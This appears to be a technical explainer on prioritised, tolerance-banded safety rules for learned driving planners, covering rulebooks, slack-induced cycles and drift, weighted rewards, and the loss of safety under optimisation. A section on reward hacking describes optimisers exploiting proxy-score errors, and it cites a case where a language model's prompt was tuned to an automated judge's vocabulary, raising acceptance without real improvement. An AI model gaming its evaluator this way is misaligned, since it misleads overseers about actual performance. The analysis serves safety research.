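# Prioritised safety rules with tolerance bands in learned planners, and whether the bands hold under optimisation

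## How ranking by priority with tolerance bands works

An automated car or mobile robot uses software called a planner to work out several possible movements for the next few seconds, compare them and choose one to carry out. The planner represents each movement as a trajectory, a sequence of states that give position, heading and speed at short intervals. It is a learned planner if a trained model produces the proposals, the predictions about other road users, the scores, or any combination of these. In *RECTOR* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026), for example, a neural network proposes six five-second driving trajectories of fifty states each, and a separate routine picks one.

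That routine needs a criterion, and the demands on a car conflict. It should hit nothing, obey the law, keep to its lane, make progress and give its passengers a smooth ride. Designers can combine these demands into one number with a weighted sum (scalarisation). Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, object that setting the weights usually takes considerable expertise and preliminary work, because the objectives tend to come in units that can't be converted into one another, such as money, time and carbon emissions. The alternative is to rank the rules by importance and use a lower-ranked rule only to choose between options that tie on all the higher-ranked ones.

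### Violation scores and strict priority

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) set out this approach for nuTonomy's cars. A rule is a function that gives every outcome a violation score, which is zero for full compliance and higher for worse breaches. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, they recommend scoring the time the car spends above the limit. They advise against a score of 1 for any breach, since it cannot separate a brief breach from a long one. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. No outcome is forbidden, because sometimes every available trajectory is bad and the car must still take the least bad one.

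One of their road scenes illustrates the ranking. A car is travelling too fast to stop for an obstacle in its lane. Trajectory *a* stays in the lane and hits the obstacle. Trajectory *b* swerves across a double solid line and hits nothing. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the planner compares collision scores first and chooses *b*, which has the lower one, without checking the line rule. If both trajectories had cleared the obstacle with the same collision score, the planner would have used the line rule to choose between them.

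This is lexicographic order, as in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. Trajectory *x* beats trajectory *y* if *x* has the lower violation score on the first rule where their scores differ. Censi and his co-authors prove that this ranking is transitive, meaning that if *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *y* is at least as good as *z*, then *x* is at least as good as *z*. Adding a tolerance can make the ranking intransitive.

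### Why designers add a band

Under strict priority, lower rules matter only when trajectories tie on every rule above them, and exact ties are rare because violation scores are mostly continuous. The planner also computes these scores from sensor readings and predictions that contain errors. If one trajectory has a safety violation score of 0.0413 and another has 0.0415, strict priority picks the first, even though the difference may be noise and the first may be far less comfortable or break the law. In practice, the top rule would settle nearly every choice and the lower rules would rarely affect the result.

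Psychologists and economists faced this problem long before roboticists. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, imagines an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. When two candidates differ by less than three IQ points, the employer therefore hires the more experienced one. Manzini and Martiotti (2012), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, describe a house buyer who puts price first but would still pay a few dollars more for a much better neighbourhood. A band that allows for measurement error should be as wide as that error, whereas a band that ignores trivial differences should be as wide as the loss the designers would knowingly accept.

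### Three kinds of band

An absolute threshold is a fixed value beyond which improvement no longer counts. Tercan and Prabhu give the everyday example "I need to get there in 30 minutes". They write the threshold for scores where higher is better. Each objective except the last has a threshold τ, and the ranking compares min(u, τ) instead of the raw score u. Two options that both reach τ tie, and the next objective decides. For a violation score v, where lower is better, the same operation is max(v, τ), so every violation up to τ counts as τ.

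Relative slack starts from the best option on offer. The planner takes the whole pool of candidates, finds the lowest violation score S* on the top rule, and keeps every candidate whose score S satisfies

S ≤ S* + ε,

where ε is the slack. It then repeats the step with the next rule, using only the survivors and a new S* computed among them. In everyday terms, the traveller now accepts any route at most 20% slower than the fastest. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same filter to the actions of a learning agent, with estimates of long-run reward in place of violation scores. They note that the slack can also be a proportion of the best value, as in the 20% example. Terminology varies here: Tercan and Prabhu call a fixed distance from the best option "absolute slacking", although it is relative slack in the sense used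 throughout these pages.

A rule margin sits inside the definition of a single rule. The speed rule in RECTOR counts a violation only above the limit plus 5 mph, so the raw violation at any moment is

max(0, speed − limit − 5 mph).

A margin sets any smaller excess to zero before trajectories are compared. It allows small excesses of any duration, whereas a threshold on the total allows short excesses of any size. For a rule that counts seconds above 45 km/h, a margin of 8 km/h (about 5 mph) gives a score of zero to a car that does 50 km/h for a full minute and a score of two to a car that does 90 km/h for two seconds. With no margin but a threshold of three seconds, the first car scores sixty and falls well outside the band, while the second ties with a car that never exceeded the limit.

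### Three trajectories and a cycle

Suppose that a planner ranks by safety first and comfort second, with a slack of 0.10 on safety and none on comfort. It has three candidates:

| Trajectory | Safety violation | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | lowest |
| B | 0.08 | middle |
| C | 0.16 | highest |

A and B differ by 0.08 on safety, which is within the slack, so comfort determines their order and B beats A. B and C also differ by 0.08, so C beats B on comfort. A and C differ by 0.16, which exceeds the slack, so safety determines their order and A beats C. The pairwise ranking is circular, so no trajectory is best.

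Tversky described the same structure using three job applicants and called it a lexicographic semiorder. Its preferences can form a cycle because A can be close enough to B, and B to C, without A being close enough to C. He also pointed out that a single numerical scale can represent a set of preferences only if they are transitive. No reward function, whatever its weights, can therefore reproduce these pairwise preferences, because it would have to reward B more than A, C more than B, and A more than C.

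People find it hard to notice such circles in their own preferences. Tversky screened eighteen students, kept the eight who seemed likely to choose in circles, and offered them five gambles that ran in small, even steps from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. Six of the eight did choose in circles, mostly taking the higher payoff between neighbouring gambles and the better odds between distant ones. Afterwards they told him they were almost certain their preferences were transitive. *Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, reconsiders his data and argues that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preference in people is still lacking. That dispute is about human behaviour and does not affect the arithmetic of A, B and C.

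Filtering the whole pool avoids the cycle. The lowest safety violation among A, B and C is 0.00, so the filter keeps A and B, whose violations are no more than 0.10. B is then chosen because it is the more comfortable of the two. Manzini and Mariotti likewise define their choice procedure through successive "survivor sets", so that it can still give one answer when pairwise preferences are cyclic. Hajieghrary and colleagues give the same reason for pruning against the pool's minimum in RECTOR.

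But the choice now depends on which trajectories are in the pool. If A is removed, the lowest remaining violation is 0.08, so the filter keeps everything up to 0.18. B and C both survive, and C is chosen for comfort. A is not selected in either case, yet its presence determines whether B or C is. This matters a great deal for a learned planner because the trained model supplies the pool. If the model doesn't propose a trajectory as safe as A, the selector accepts twice the violation, and the choice still counts as within the slack. Relative slack limits only how much worse the chosen trajectory can be than the safest one in the pool, however unsafe that one is.

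### Drift, and why a fixed threshold prevents it

The cycle causes a practical problem for a procedure that keeps one current trajectory, tries variations, and switches whenever a variation ranks higher. Starting from A, it moves to B and then to C. Suppose it then finds D, with a violation of 0.24 and still more comfort, then E with 0.32, and continues in this way. Each switch adds 0.08 to the violation, which is within the slack of 0.10, so it passes the test. After ten switches the violation is 0.80, eight times the slack. In general, *n* switches can increase the violation by up to *n* × ε. A direct comparison with A would have rejected C and everything after it, but the procedure never makes that comparison because it no longer holds A.

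Pool filtering also drifts if the planner builds each new pool around the last winner. For example, it might pick B from {A, B, C}, then C from {B, C, D}, then D from {C, D, E}. To prevent this, the planner can store the lowest safety violation it has found so far and require the violation of every later choice to be within ε of that value. The total loss in safety relative to the best trajectory found is then at most one band, however many steps the search takes.

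An absolute threshold needs no anchor. If τ is 0.10, each safety violation v is replaced by max(v, 0.10), so A and B both become 0.10 and C stays at 0.16. Comfort then ranks B above A, and safety ranks both above C. Removing A does not change the order of B and C, because each trajectory's clipped score depends on that trajectory alone. The ranking is lexicographic order on the clipped scores, so it is transitive. Step-by-step improvement can raise the violation to 0.10 at most, because a trajectory above the threshold cannot beat one at or below it. A rule margin has the same property, since it also alters each score before any comparison.

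Fixed values also have drawbacks. In a difficult scene, every candidate may score above τ. The ranking then reverts to strict priority, and noise decides between scores such as 0.31 and 0.32. Noise also decides near the threshold, where 0.099 counts as perfect and 0.101 does not. Rounding the scores, which Skalse and colleagues mention as another way to get a tolerance, also removes the cycle but creates a similar threshold at every boundary between rounded values. Designers using fixed values must also know in advance what level of safety the scene allows. Relative slack adapts to each scene without that knowledge, but its rankings depend on which candidates are in the pool.

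### Three ways to optimise against a ranking

How much a tolerance band weakens a higher-priority rule depends on how trajectories are optimised. A planner can choose among given candidates or search for new ones, or its developers can train the model that proposes them. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, similarly compares training weights, selecting among outputs and revising prompts for language models. Much of the reasoning about training and selection also applies to trajectories.

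Choosing among proposals is the most limited of these methods, because the selector can return only what the model has proposed. If it picks from *n* independent proposals, selection can make a trajectory at most *n* times as likely as before. Wahi notes that larger pools still expose rarer scoring errors. If one proposal in a hundred has a flaw that the safety score misses, a pool of six contains at least one such proposal about 6% of the time, and a pool of a hundred about 63% of the time. If the flaw also makes the trajectory more comfortable, the ranking will tend to pick that trajectory.

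Search lets the planner go beyond the trajectories the model proposes by itself. The planner alters a trajectory, scores it again, and keeps moving toward a better rank. It can reach a flaw that would rarely appear in a random pool, and search is the setting in which drift through pairwise comparison can occur.

Training changes the model so that it produces well-ranked trajectories more often from the start. Wahi observes that in language models this can make behaviour that was extremely unlikely before training easy to reach and reusable on every later input. A flaw that a selector might exploit in one scene can then affect the planner's behaviour across many scenes. Wahi also warns against treating distance from the original model as a measure of danger, because a small change can concentrate on a nearby scoring error, while a large one can lead to behaviour that is scored accurately.

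Under all three methods, extra violation within the band is not penalised, while extra comfort still improves a plan's ranking. A thorough optimiser therefore ends near the edge of the band wherever safety and comfort conflict. Designers who set ε at 0.10 as a rare allowance should expect violations close to 0.10 as the usual result. The planner is still working as specified, because the designers allowed violations of that size.

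### Reward hacking

The malfunction begins with the gap between the real risk of a crash and the safety score that stands in for it, a proxy computed from predicted positions. Reward hacking means improving a proxy in ways that do not improve, or that worsen, the real quantity. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) connects this idea to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

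Definitions of reward hacking differ in how much harm they require. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) reserves the term for a policy that maximises the proxy while the true reward falls. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition from Laidlaw and others, in which the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and fully optimising the proxy must lead to a lower true reward than the reference policy achieved. For a planner, the test is whether the car is worse after optimisation than before. Wahi uses the term more broadly, to include cases where the real quantity does not change. In one such case, a prompt was revised to use an automated judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of a language model's explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in finding defects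 did not change.

An inaccurate proxy can lead to hacking when its errors favour some trajectories over others, because the optimiser then selects the favoured ones. If the score is wrong by the same amount for every trajectory, it still ranks them correctly, and optimisation does no harm.

### Three tests of survival

A band can therefore hold in one sense and fail in another, and it helps to test each sense separately.

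A band holds on the score if the chosen trajectory's violation score is within ε of the best available score, or below τ where the band is a threshold. Anyone with the scores can check this by subtraction. Pool filtering meets this test for the top rule by construction, as long as the best score is taken from its own pool. Unanchored pairwise improvement can fail it.

The planner can give up more actual safety than the slack ε permits. Suppose that every score in the pool lies within *e* of the true violation. The chosen trajectory may be worse than its score by *e*, and the truly safest trajectory may be better than its score by *e*, so the real loss can reach ε + 2*e*. With a slack of 0.10 and errors of up to 0.05, the real loss can reach 0.20. The limit *e* must hold for the trajectories that the optimiser actually picks. A small average error over ordinary driving is not enough, because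 optimisation selects for unusual cases. Since nobody can observe true safety directly, Wahi advises using independent tests or expert review and stating exactly what they measure.

A car replans many times on one journey, so small losses at each decision can add up. For the learning agents of Skalse and colleagues, a tolerance of τ per decision can lead to a total loss of up to τ/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ is a number below one that shrinks rewards with each further step into the future. A planner's tolerance band holds over the whole drive only if the total loss stays within what its designers meant to allow. Establishing this requires either a limit on the total or evidence from full drives in which other road users react to the car.

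## Rulebooks for self-driving cars: writing the rules and turning them into one reward

A complete ranking of driving rules requires decisions that designers may not be ready to make. Avoiding a collision matters more than a smooth ride, but whether a car should cross a lane line or squeeze past a parked van is harder to settle in advance. Censi and colleagues define a rulebook as a set of rules with a pre-order, a priority relation that need not rank every pair of rules. One rule may outrank another, two rules may be equivalent and share a rank, or two rules may be incomparable, meaning that nobody has yet decided which matters more. Trajectory *x* is at least as good as trajectory *y* if, for every rule on which *x* does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which *x* does better. When the rules are ranked in a single line from most to least important, this definition gives ordinary lexicographic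 order.

### An unfinished order and how to finish it

One of their examples has a car approaching an obstacle, with four trajectories to choose from:

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Leaves the lane | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| b | no | no | yes | second |
| c | no | yes | no | third |
| d | no | yes | no | longest |

The blockage rule ranks first and path length last. Lane keeping and clearance rank between them and are incomparable, meaning neither outranks the other. Trajectory *a* is the worst because it is the only one that is blocked. Trajectory *c* is better than *d* because it is shorter and otherwise the same. But *b* breaks one of the two incomparable rules and *c* breaks the other, so the planner's developers can implement either trajectory.

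Incomparable trajectories are not tied. Trajectory *b* is incomparable with both *c* and *d*, yet *c* beats *d*. A planner that treated *b* and *c* as tied and then compared their path lengths would always pick *b*, so lane keeping would in effect outrank clearance even though nobody had decided it should.

Developers complete the order with three operations. Priority refinement ranks two rules that were incomparable. Aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, for instance by a weighted sum with positive weights. Augmentation adds a new rule below all the existing ones. Censi and colleagues prove that all three operations preserve every strict preference between trajectories, so a country could publish a short rulebook and manufacturers could extend it without reversing any of those preferences. At the time, nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. The team estimated that full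 coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups.

In the obstacle example, ranking lane keeping above clearance makes *b* the best trajectory, and the opposite ranking makes *c* the best. When the team ran both rankings on their test car's planner, the first kept the car in its lane, close to a stationary vehicle, and the second took it over the lane line.

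Adding a tolerance band is not one of these operations. If *x* beats *y* by 0.01 on clearance, any refinement must keep that preference, but a band of 0.10 cancels it and lets a lower rule reverse it. Whoever writes the shared upper part of a rulebook therefore has to set the bands there, because a manufacturer that adds them later changes the specification.

### The tolerance inside a learned clearance

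Many rules already contain a tolerance. In the overtaking experiment the clearance score is

max(0, C₀ − distance to the stationary vehicle),

so every path at least C₀ away scores exactly zero. Such paths tie, even though distance is continuous, and the next rule decides between them. C₀ works as a rule margin, and its size determines how often clearance matters at all.

Censi and colleagues suggest learning values such as C₀ from driving data, so that the car adapts to local habits. They claim that because the safety rules stay at the top, the system can adapt "without ever compromising safety, not even with adversarial data".

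The claim is correct about scores, because a trajectory with a worse score on the top rule cannot beat one with a better score, however badly C₀ is set. It holds for actual safety only if the top rule measures danger correctly. Suppose that the planner can misjudge the edge of a parked car by 30 cm, and that corrupted data have lowered C₀ from one metre to 10 cm. A path 20 cm from the estimated edge now scores zero on both collision and clearance, but the car may still scrape the parked car. A one-metre clearance would have allowed for this error, which the collision rule cannot detect. In most ordinary driving, the top rules are likewise tied at zero, and the learned values decide what the car does.

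In the team's own collision experiment, the optimiser worked correctly throughout, and the definition of the top score determined which vehicle the car hit. The team made two vehicles suddenly appear to the planner about 12 metres ahead, each moving towards the car at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 metres to stop. The collision score was the car's expected speed at impact. With a single collision rule, the best trajectory swerved into the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. The team then split the rule in two, ranking collisions that would be the car's fault above those caused by others. The best trajectory now stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving against the traffic.

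### Giving up rules from the bottom

A rulebook ranks trajectories but does not produce them. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour et al., 2021) builds the ranking into the controller. It sorts the rules into priority classes so that any two rules can be compared. The controller first tries to satisfy every rule. If it finds no feasible trajectory, it releases the lowest class and tries again, then the second-lowest alone, then both together, then the third-lowest. Three classes give eight combinations of released and enforced classes, and the highest class stays in force through the first four.

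Each rule in force becomes a control barrier function, an inequality on the steering and acceleration commands that stops a car that satisfies the rule from breaking it. When a rule is released, the controller adds the square of its violation to the objective it minimises, with a larger weight for more important rules. Within each attempt, the controller therefore trades the released rules off against one another in a weighted sum.

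The team tested this on three simulated streets, with eight rules and violation scores between 0 and 1. On the first street, the car could not keep its distance from both a parked and a moving vehicle at normal speed. The controller relaxed only the minimum-speed rule, and its trajectory scored 0.539 on that rule and zero on the others.

The third street, where a pedestrian had just got out of a parked vehicle, exposed a problem with the order of the rules. Releasing the minimum-speed rule was again enough, and the resulting trajectory stopped behind the parked vehicle. This was correct by the team's definition, since no other trajectory violated the priorities less. But the team noted that stopping might not be desirable, and released lane keeping and comfort as well. The car then went round the parked vehicle, with a lane-keeping score of 0.058 and a minimum-speed score of 0.359. A threshold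 of 0.06 on lane keeping would have made this exception part of the specification. Both trajectories would have counted as keeping the lane, and the choice between them would have depended on minimum speed, presumably favouring the one that kept moving.

Xiao and colleagues also use the method to grade trajectories, which pass only if the controller cannot find a better one. On the third street, a trajectory they drew by hand scored 0.01 on clearance from moving vehicles and 0.025 on lane keeping. It failed because the controller found one with perfect clearance, a lane-keeping score of 0.028 and a minimum-speed score of 0.742. Their scoring formula implies that the failed trajectory fell short of the required clearance by only about 2% of its top-speed value, averaged over the drive. To remove that shortfall, the car gave up most of its required minimum speed. The team acknowledge that a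 test with no tolerance may fail too many trajectories and propose a "Provisional Pass" for near misses, which amounts to a tolerance band.

### Thresholds on risk

So far each trajectory has had one known outcome. In traffic, the same manoeuvre can end well or badly depending on what other drivers do. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, extends the rulebooks that she and her nuTonomy colleagues introduced to this case. Each rule gets a risk measure, which turns a spread of possible violation scores into one number, and a threshold γ for the largest acceptable risk. Policies are then compared on their excess risk,

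max(0, risk − γ).

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Suppose one way of merging onto a motorway always gives a violation score of 0.02, and another gives a score of 0 in 99% of cases and 1 in the remaining 1%. The second has the lower average, 0.01 against 0.02. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages only the worst cases. Over the worst 5%, the first merge scores 0.02 and the second 0.20. With γ at 0.05 on this measure, only the first is acceptable.

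Because γ is an absolute threshold, comparisons between policies cannot form a cycle. If some policy can satisfy a rule, the method discards the policies that don't and uses the next rule to choose among the rest. If no policy can satisfy the rule, the method looks for the lowest risk, and the tolerance band no longer applies.

Wongpiromsarn also deals with a search that runs out of time. Her algorithm divides the space of policies into boxes and evaluates the risk at the centre of each. It then bounds the risk across the whole box, using a limit on how fast risk can change between policies, and discards boxes that cannot contain a policy as good as the best found so far. When it stops, it reports for each rule a proven limit on how far the chosen policy falls short of the best available. It also uses the best value found for each rule as a cut-off when searching on later rules, so improving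 comfort cannot worsen the safety level already reached.

The proof requires a known limit on the rate of change. In her synthetic test, a formula gives a sufficient limit of 10.31, and she uses 11. A traffic simulator has no such formula. If the assumed limit is too low, the algorithm can discard the box that holds the safest policy and still issue a certificate. The risks themselves come from a model of other drivers, so the guarantee covers the modelled risk, which may differ from the risk on the road.

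### One reward for passing and failing

Trying combinations of released rules becomes expensive, because *N* rules allow 2ᴺ of them. Standard optimisers would rather have one number to maximise. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, turn the order into such a number. They start from which rules a trajectory satisfies. With three rules, a trajectory that satisfies only the first ranks above one that satisfies only the second and third. Each rule *i* also has a robustness ρᵢ, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the rule, negative if it breaks it, and larger in size the clearer the result. The reward is the sum over all rules of

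aᴺ⁻ⁱ⁺¹ × step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/N,

where *a* is greater than 2 and the step function is 1 for a satisfied rule and 0 for a broken one.

The planner uses *a* = 2.01. With six rules, satisfying the first earns 65.9 points, and satisfying the other five earns 32.8, 16.3, 8.1, 4.0 and 2.0, which add up to 63.3. The first rule is worth 2.6 points more than all the others together. The remaining term, the average robustness, can change the total by at most 2.01, which is less than that gap. The same holds at every level, so a higher rank always means a higher reward.

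This reward ranks trajectories mainly by which rules they break and gives little weight to how badly they break them. If every option leads to a collision, all of them lose the 65.9 points, and the severity of the breach changes the reward only through the average, by at most a sixth of a point. Not crossing a solid line is worth 32.8 points, so a car that could soften an impact by crossing the line would stay in its lane and hit harder. This contradicts the advice of Censi's team that a rule should above all specify what to do when the car has to break it.

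A gradient-based optimiser cannot use a step function, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. Veer and colleagues replace it with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and set its sharpness with a constant *c*. Their proof covers only the step version, and the smooth version can reverse the ranking of two trajectories. In the two-rule reward that they plot, with *a* = 2.01 and *c* = 30, a trajectory that satisfies the first rule with a robustness of 0.05 and breaks the second with −1 gets a reward of 2.83. A trajectory that breaks the first rule with −0.05 and satisfies the second with 1 gets 3.22, although it should rank lower. With these values on the second rule, the ranking reverses whenever both trajectories lie within about 0.06 of the first rule's boundary. This tolerance is a side effect of *c* rather than a deliberate choice, and it includes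 trajectories that break the first rule.

A larger *c* narrows this zone but flattens the curve everywhere else. At *c* = 30, the sigmoid gives a slope of about 0.00004 to a trajectory that breaks the first rule with a robustness of −0.5. The average term adds 0.5 for each rule, so far from the boundary both rules have equal weight in the gradient.

The planner does most of its search before it uses gradients. It builds 7,776 rough trajectories from combinations of braking, accelerating and steering, picks the one with the highest reward, and improves it with ten gradient steps. In simulation it produced about seven to ten plans a second. It crossed a dashed line to avoid a stopped car when there was a gap in the next lane, used the shoulder when there was none, and stopped when it was moving slowly enough to do so. The planner had the true movements of the other vehicles in these tests,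 so the results do not show how the reward behaves when a learned model predicts those movements.

### Weights for graded scores

Severity can count at every level if the reward uses the violation scores themselves, at the price of much steeper weights. Suppose that there are four rules with scores *v*₁ to *v*₄ between 0 and 1, and that the planner minimises

B⁴*v*₁ + B³*v*₂ + B²*v*₃ + B*v*₄

for some base *B*. Let *x* beat *y* by a gap *g* on the first rule. That saves *x* a penalty of *g*B⁴. In the worst case *x* scores 1 on each of the other rules and *y* scores 0, which costs *x*

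B³ + B² + B = (B⁴ − B)/(B − 1) < B⁴/(B − 1).

So *x* is certain to win if *g* is at least 1/(B − 1). The same calculation with fewer terms gives the same condition for the second and third rules, as long as the scores above them are equal. To preserve the order for every gap of 0.001 or more, *B* must be 1,001. The weights are then:

| Rule | Weight | Penalty for a gap of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| First | about 1.004 × 10¹² | about 1.004 × 10⁹ |
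| Second | about 1.003 × 10⁹ | about 1.003 × 10⁶ |
| Third | 1,002,001 | about 1,002 |
| Fourth | 1,001 | about 1 |

Gaps smaller than 0.001 still change the weighted sum, so they do not become ties. With these weights, a difference of 0.0002 on safety, which may be only noise, counts for as much as a difference of 0.2 on the second rule. A weighted sum therefore does not solve the problem that tolerance bands were meant to solve.

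The difference is easier to see with a wider resolution, such as 0.10, where *B* is 11 and the weights for two rules are 121 and 11. Suppose *x* has a perfect safety score and *y* has a safety violation of 0.08, so *y* loses 9.68 points. If *x* is worse on comfort by the full range of 1, it loses 11 points and *y* scores higher. If *x* is worse on comfort by only 0.5, it loses 5.5 points and scores higher than *y*. A tolerance band of 0.10 would have picked *y* both times, because the safety scores would have tied and any advantage in comfort would have decided the choice.

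This weighting limits the safety lost under optimisation. The trajectory with the lowest total penalty is always less than 1/(B − 1) worse on the first rule than the safest available one, because otherwise the safest one would have the lower total. The limit holds however long the search runs. Each trajectory has one fixed penalty, so a series of small improvements cannot add up to a large loss as it can with pairwise slack. A designer willing to give up just under 0.10 on safety can use *B* = 11, which makes the top weight for four rules only 14,641. But the limit applies to the score, and errors in the score add to it as before.

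Tolerance bands set as absolute thresholds or rule margins can be built into a single reward, because they change each trajectory's score before the weights apply. Relative slack cannot, because the order it gives two trajectories can depend on which others are in the pool, while a fixed penalty for each trajectory always puts the two in the same order.

### Digits and gradients

Weights near 10¹² cause rounding errors. A 32-bit floating-point number, a common format for neural networks, holds about seven significant digits, so neighbouring numbers close to 10¹² are 65,536 apart. The entire range of the fourth rule is worth 1,001, so it is lost in rounding, and the third rule is left with about 15 distinguishable values. This happens when every trajectory has a high violation of the first rule, which is when the car needs the lower-priority rules to choose well. Subtracting the violation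 that all trajectories share before adding the scores would help, but the planner would then be comparing rule by rule again.

A 64-bit floating-point number can handle four rules at this resolution, because adjacent values near 10¹² are about 0.0001 apart. It can also handle five but lacks the precision for six, and nuTonomy's engineers expected about a dozen priority groups.

The rules' gradients also differ widely in size. While the first rule still has a slope, its gradient can be a billion times larger than the fourth rule's, so comfort has almost no effect on the optimiser's steps. Once the first violation reaches zero, only the much smaller gradients remain, and a step size small enough for the first rule will barely move the trajectory for the fourth. Adam, the optimiser in Veer's planner, divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, but this helps only after the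 average has fallen. With Adam's usual settings, a billionfold drop takes about 41,000 steps. Veer's planner takes only ten steps, but it avoids the problem because pass-or-fail rules let it keep its weights small. The largest weight is about 66 with six rules, and about 133 with the seven rules that the planner uses at intersections.

### Whether a weighted sum can reproduce a priority order

When scores can take any value, no weighted sum can reproduce a strict priority order. Whatever the weights, the second rule can outweigh a small enough gap on the first. More complicated formulas fail too, because they would need a separate interval of values for each possible score on the first rule, to leave room for the second. There are uncountably many such scores, but only countably many non-overlapping intervals fit on a number line.

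The claim is wrong when gaps have a minimum size. Pass-or-fail rules and finite pools of trajectories both have a minimum gap, so suitable weights exist for both. For a pool, though, the designer has to find the smallest gap before setting the weights, and the next pool may contain a smaller one.

Penlington, Zanardi and Frazzoli (2024), in *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a penalty of the same form as the one above, with a multiplier λ in place of *B*, and increase the weights by raising λ during the optimisation. One version of their algorithm solves the problem fully at each value of λ. A faster version raises λ between individual steps. The sum matches the priority order only in the limit as λ goes to infinity. They assume that some finite value is large enough in practice, but they cannot calculate it beforehand.

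They also acknowledge the mathematical obstacle but argue that it has no practical effect, because computers store numbers with limited precision. This is partly right, since a function that reproduces the order does exist when there are finitely many possible scores. But four 32-bit scores can form far more combinations than one 32-bit number has values, so the function's output will not fit in the same format. Raising λ makes this worse. If two trajectories share an unavoidable breach of the first rule, the ratio of their penalties approaches one, and the computer eventually rounds them to the same number.

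### Seven scenes and twenty-one people

All of this takes the order itself for granted. Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*, asked whether people choose as a safety-first ranking does. They built seven scenes from real sensor data, drawn from above on a grid, with two trajectories in each. Their program ranked the trajectories by collisions and driving on walkways, then by final distance from a target, then by path length. Twenty-one participants watched short videos of both and picked one. They agreed with the program in 124 of 146 votes, or 84.9%:

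| Scene | Difference between the trajectories | Votes for the program's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One hits a vehicle | 21 of 21 |
| 2 | One drives on a walkway | 21 of 21 |
| 3 | Both are safe, one is shorter | 19 of 21 |
| 4 | One stops short of the target | 15 of 21 |
| 5 | Both miss the target, one by more | 15 of 21 |
| 6 | One hits a pedestrian | 20 of 21 |
| 7 | One hits a cyclist | 13 of 20 |

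The cyclist scene had the lowest agreement. Since almost everyone rejected the other collisions, Pohl and colleagues suspect that the seven dissenters did not notice the cyclist in the simplified drawing. They also think that some participants in scenes 4 and 5 preferred a straighter, simpler path even though it ended farther from the target.

The scenes test only part of the priority order. In two of them the safe trajectory is longer, and people chose it almost unanimously, which supports ranking safety above path length. But safety and distance from the target never conflict in these scenes, so swapping those two priorities also gives 84.9% agreement with the votes. An equal-weight sum of the three criteria agreed with only 65.1% of the votes. This is evidence against equal weights but not against weighted sums in general, because weights that favoured higher priorities strongly enough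 would have reproduced the program's ranking in all seven scenes.

The votes in scene 4 also provide a small test of tolerance. The losing trajectory stops 8 grid units short of the target, but its path is 3 units shorter than the winner's. With a tolerance band of 8 units, the distances to the target would have tied and the program would have picked the shorter path. Only six people chose that path, so overall agreement would have fallen to 78.8%. Most participants evidently did not regard 8 units as negligible. No scene tests tolerance for safety in the same way, because the unsafe trajectory always involves a collision or a long stretch on a walkway, so how much safety people would knowingly give up for a better ride remains unmeasured.

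## Slack that adds up over many decisions

A rulebook or a combined reward ranks the trajectories available at one moment, but a car chooses many times on a journey, and each choice affects the situation it faces next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy specifies an action for every state. The value V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state *s* onwards, with rewards discounted by a factor γ for each further step. Q(s, a) is the total if the agent takes action *a* first and follows the best policy afterwards. A lexicographic MDP has several rewards in order of importance, each with its own values, written V₁, V₂ and so on.

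### Strict priority over a whole run

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies preferences that no single reward can represent. It starts from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that one number per outcome can represent a person's choices between gambles if the choices meet four conditions. One condition, continuity, requires that if *p* is better than *q* and *q* is better than *r*, some mixture of *p* and *r* is exactly as good as *q*. Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity, the other three conditions still give every outcome a utility, but as a list of numbers compared lexicographically.

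Continuity fails when one outcome is so bad that no chance of it is worth taking. Suppose a designer prefers a fast safe trip to a slow safe one, but would accept no risk of a fatal crash to save time. The fast trip is better than the slow one if it has no risk of a crash and worse if the risk is even one in a billion, so no level of risk makes the two equally good. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two numbers are enough to rank the options in this case: the probability of avoiding the disaster, and the expected reward if the agent avoids it. The second number matters only when two options have the same first number.

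The impossibility result applies to a reward that must work in every environment. The paper acknowledges that a single reward may be enough if designers know the environment and it doesn't change. A finite MDP has finitely many policies that assign one action to each state, so a large enough weight on safety preserves the order, as it does for a finite pool of trajectories.

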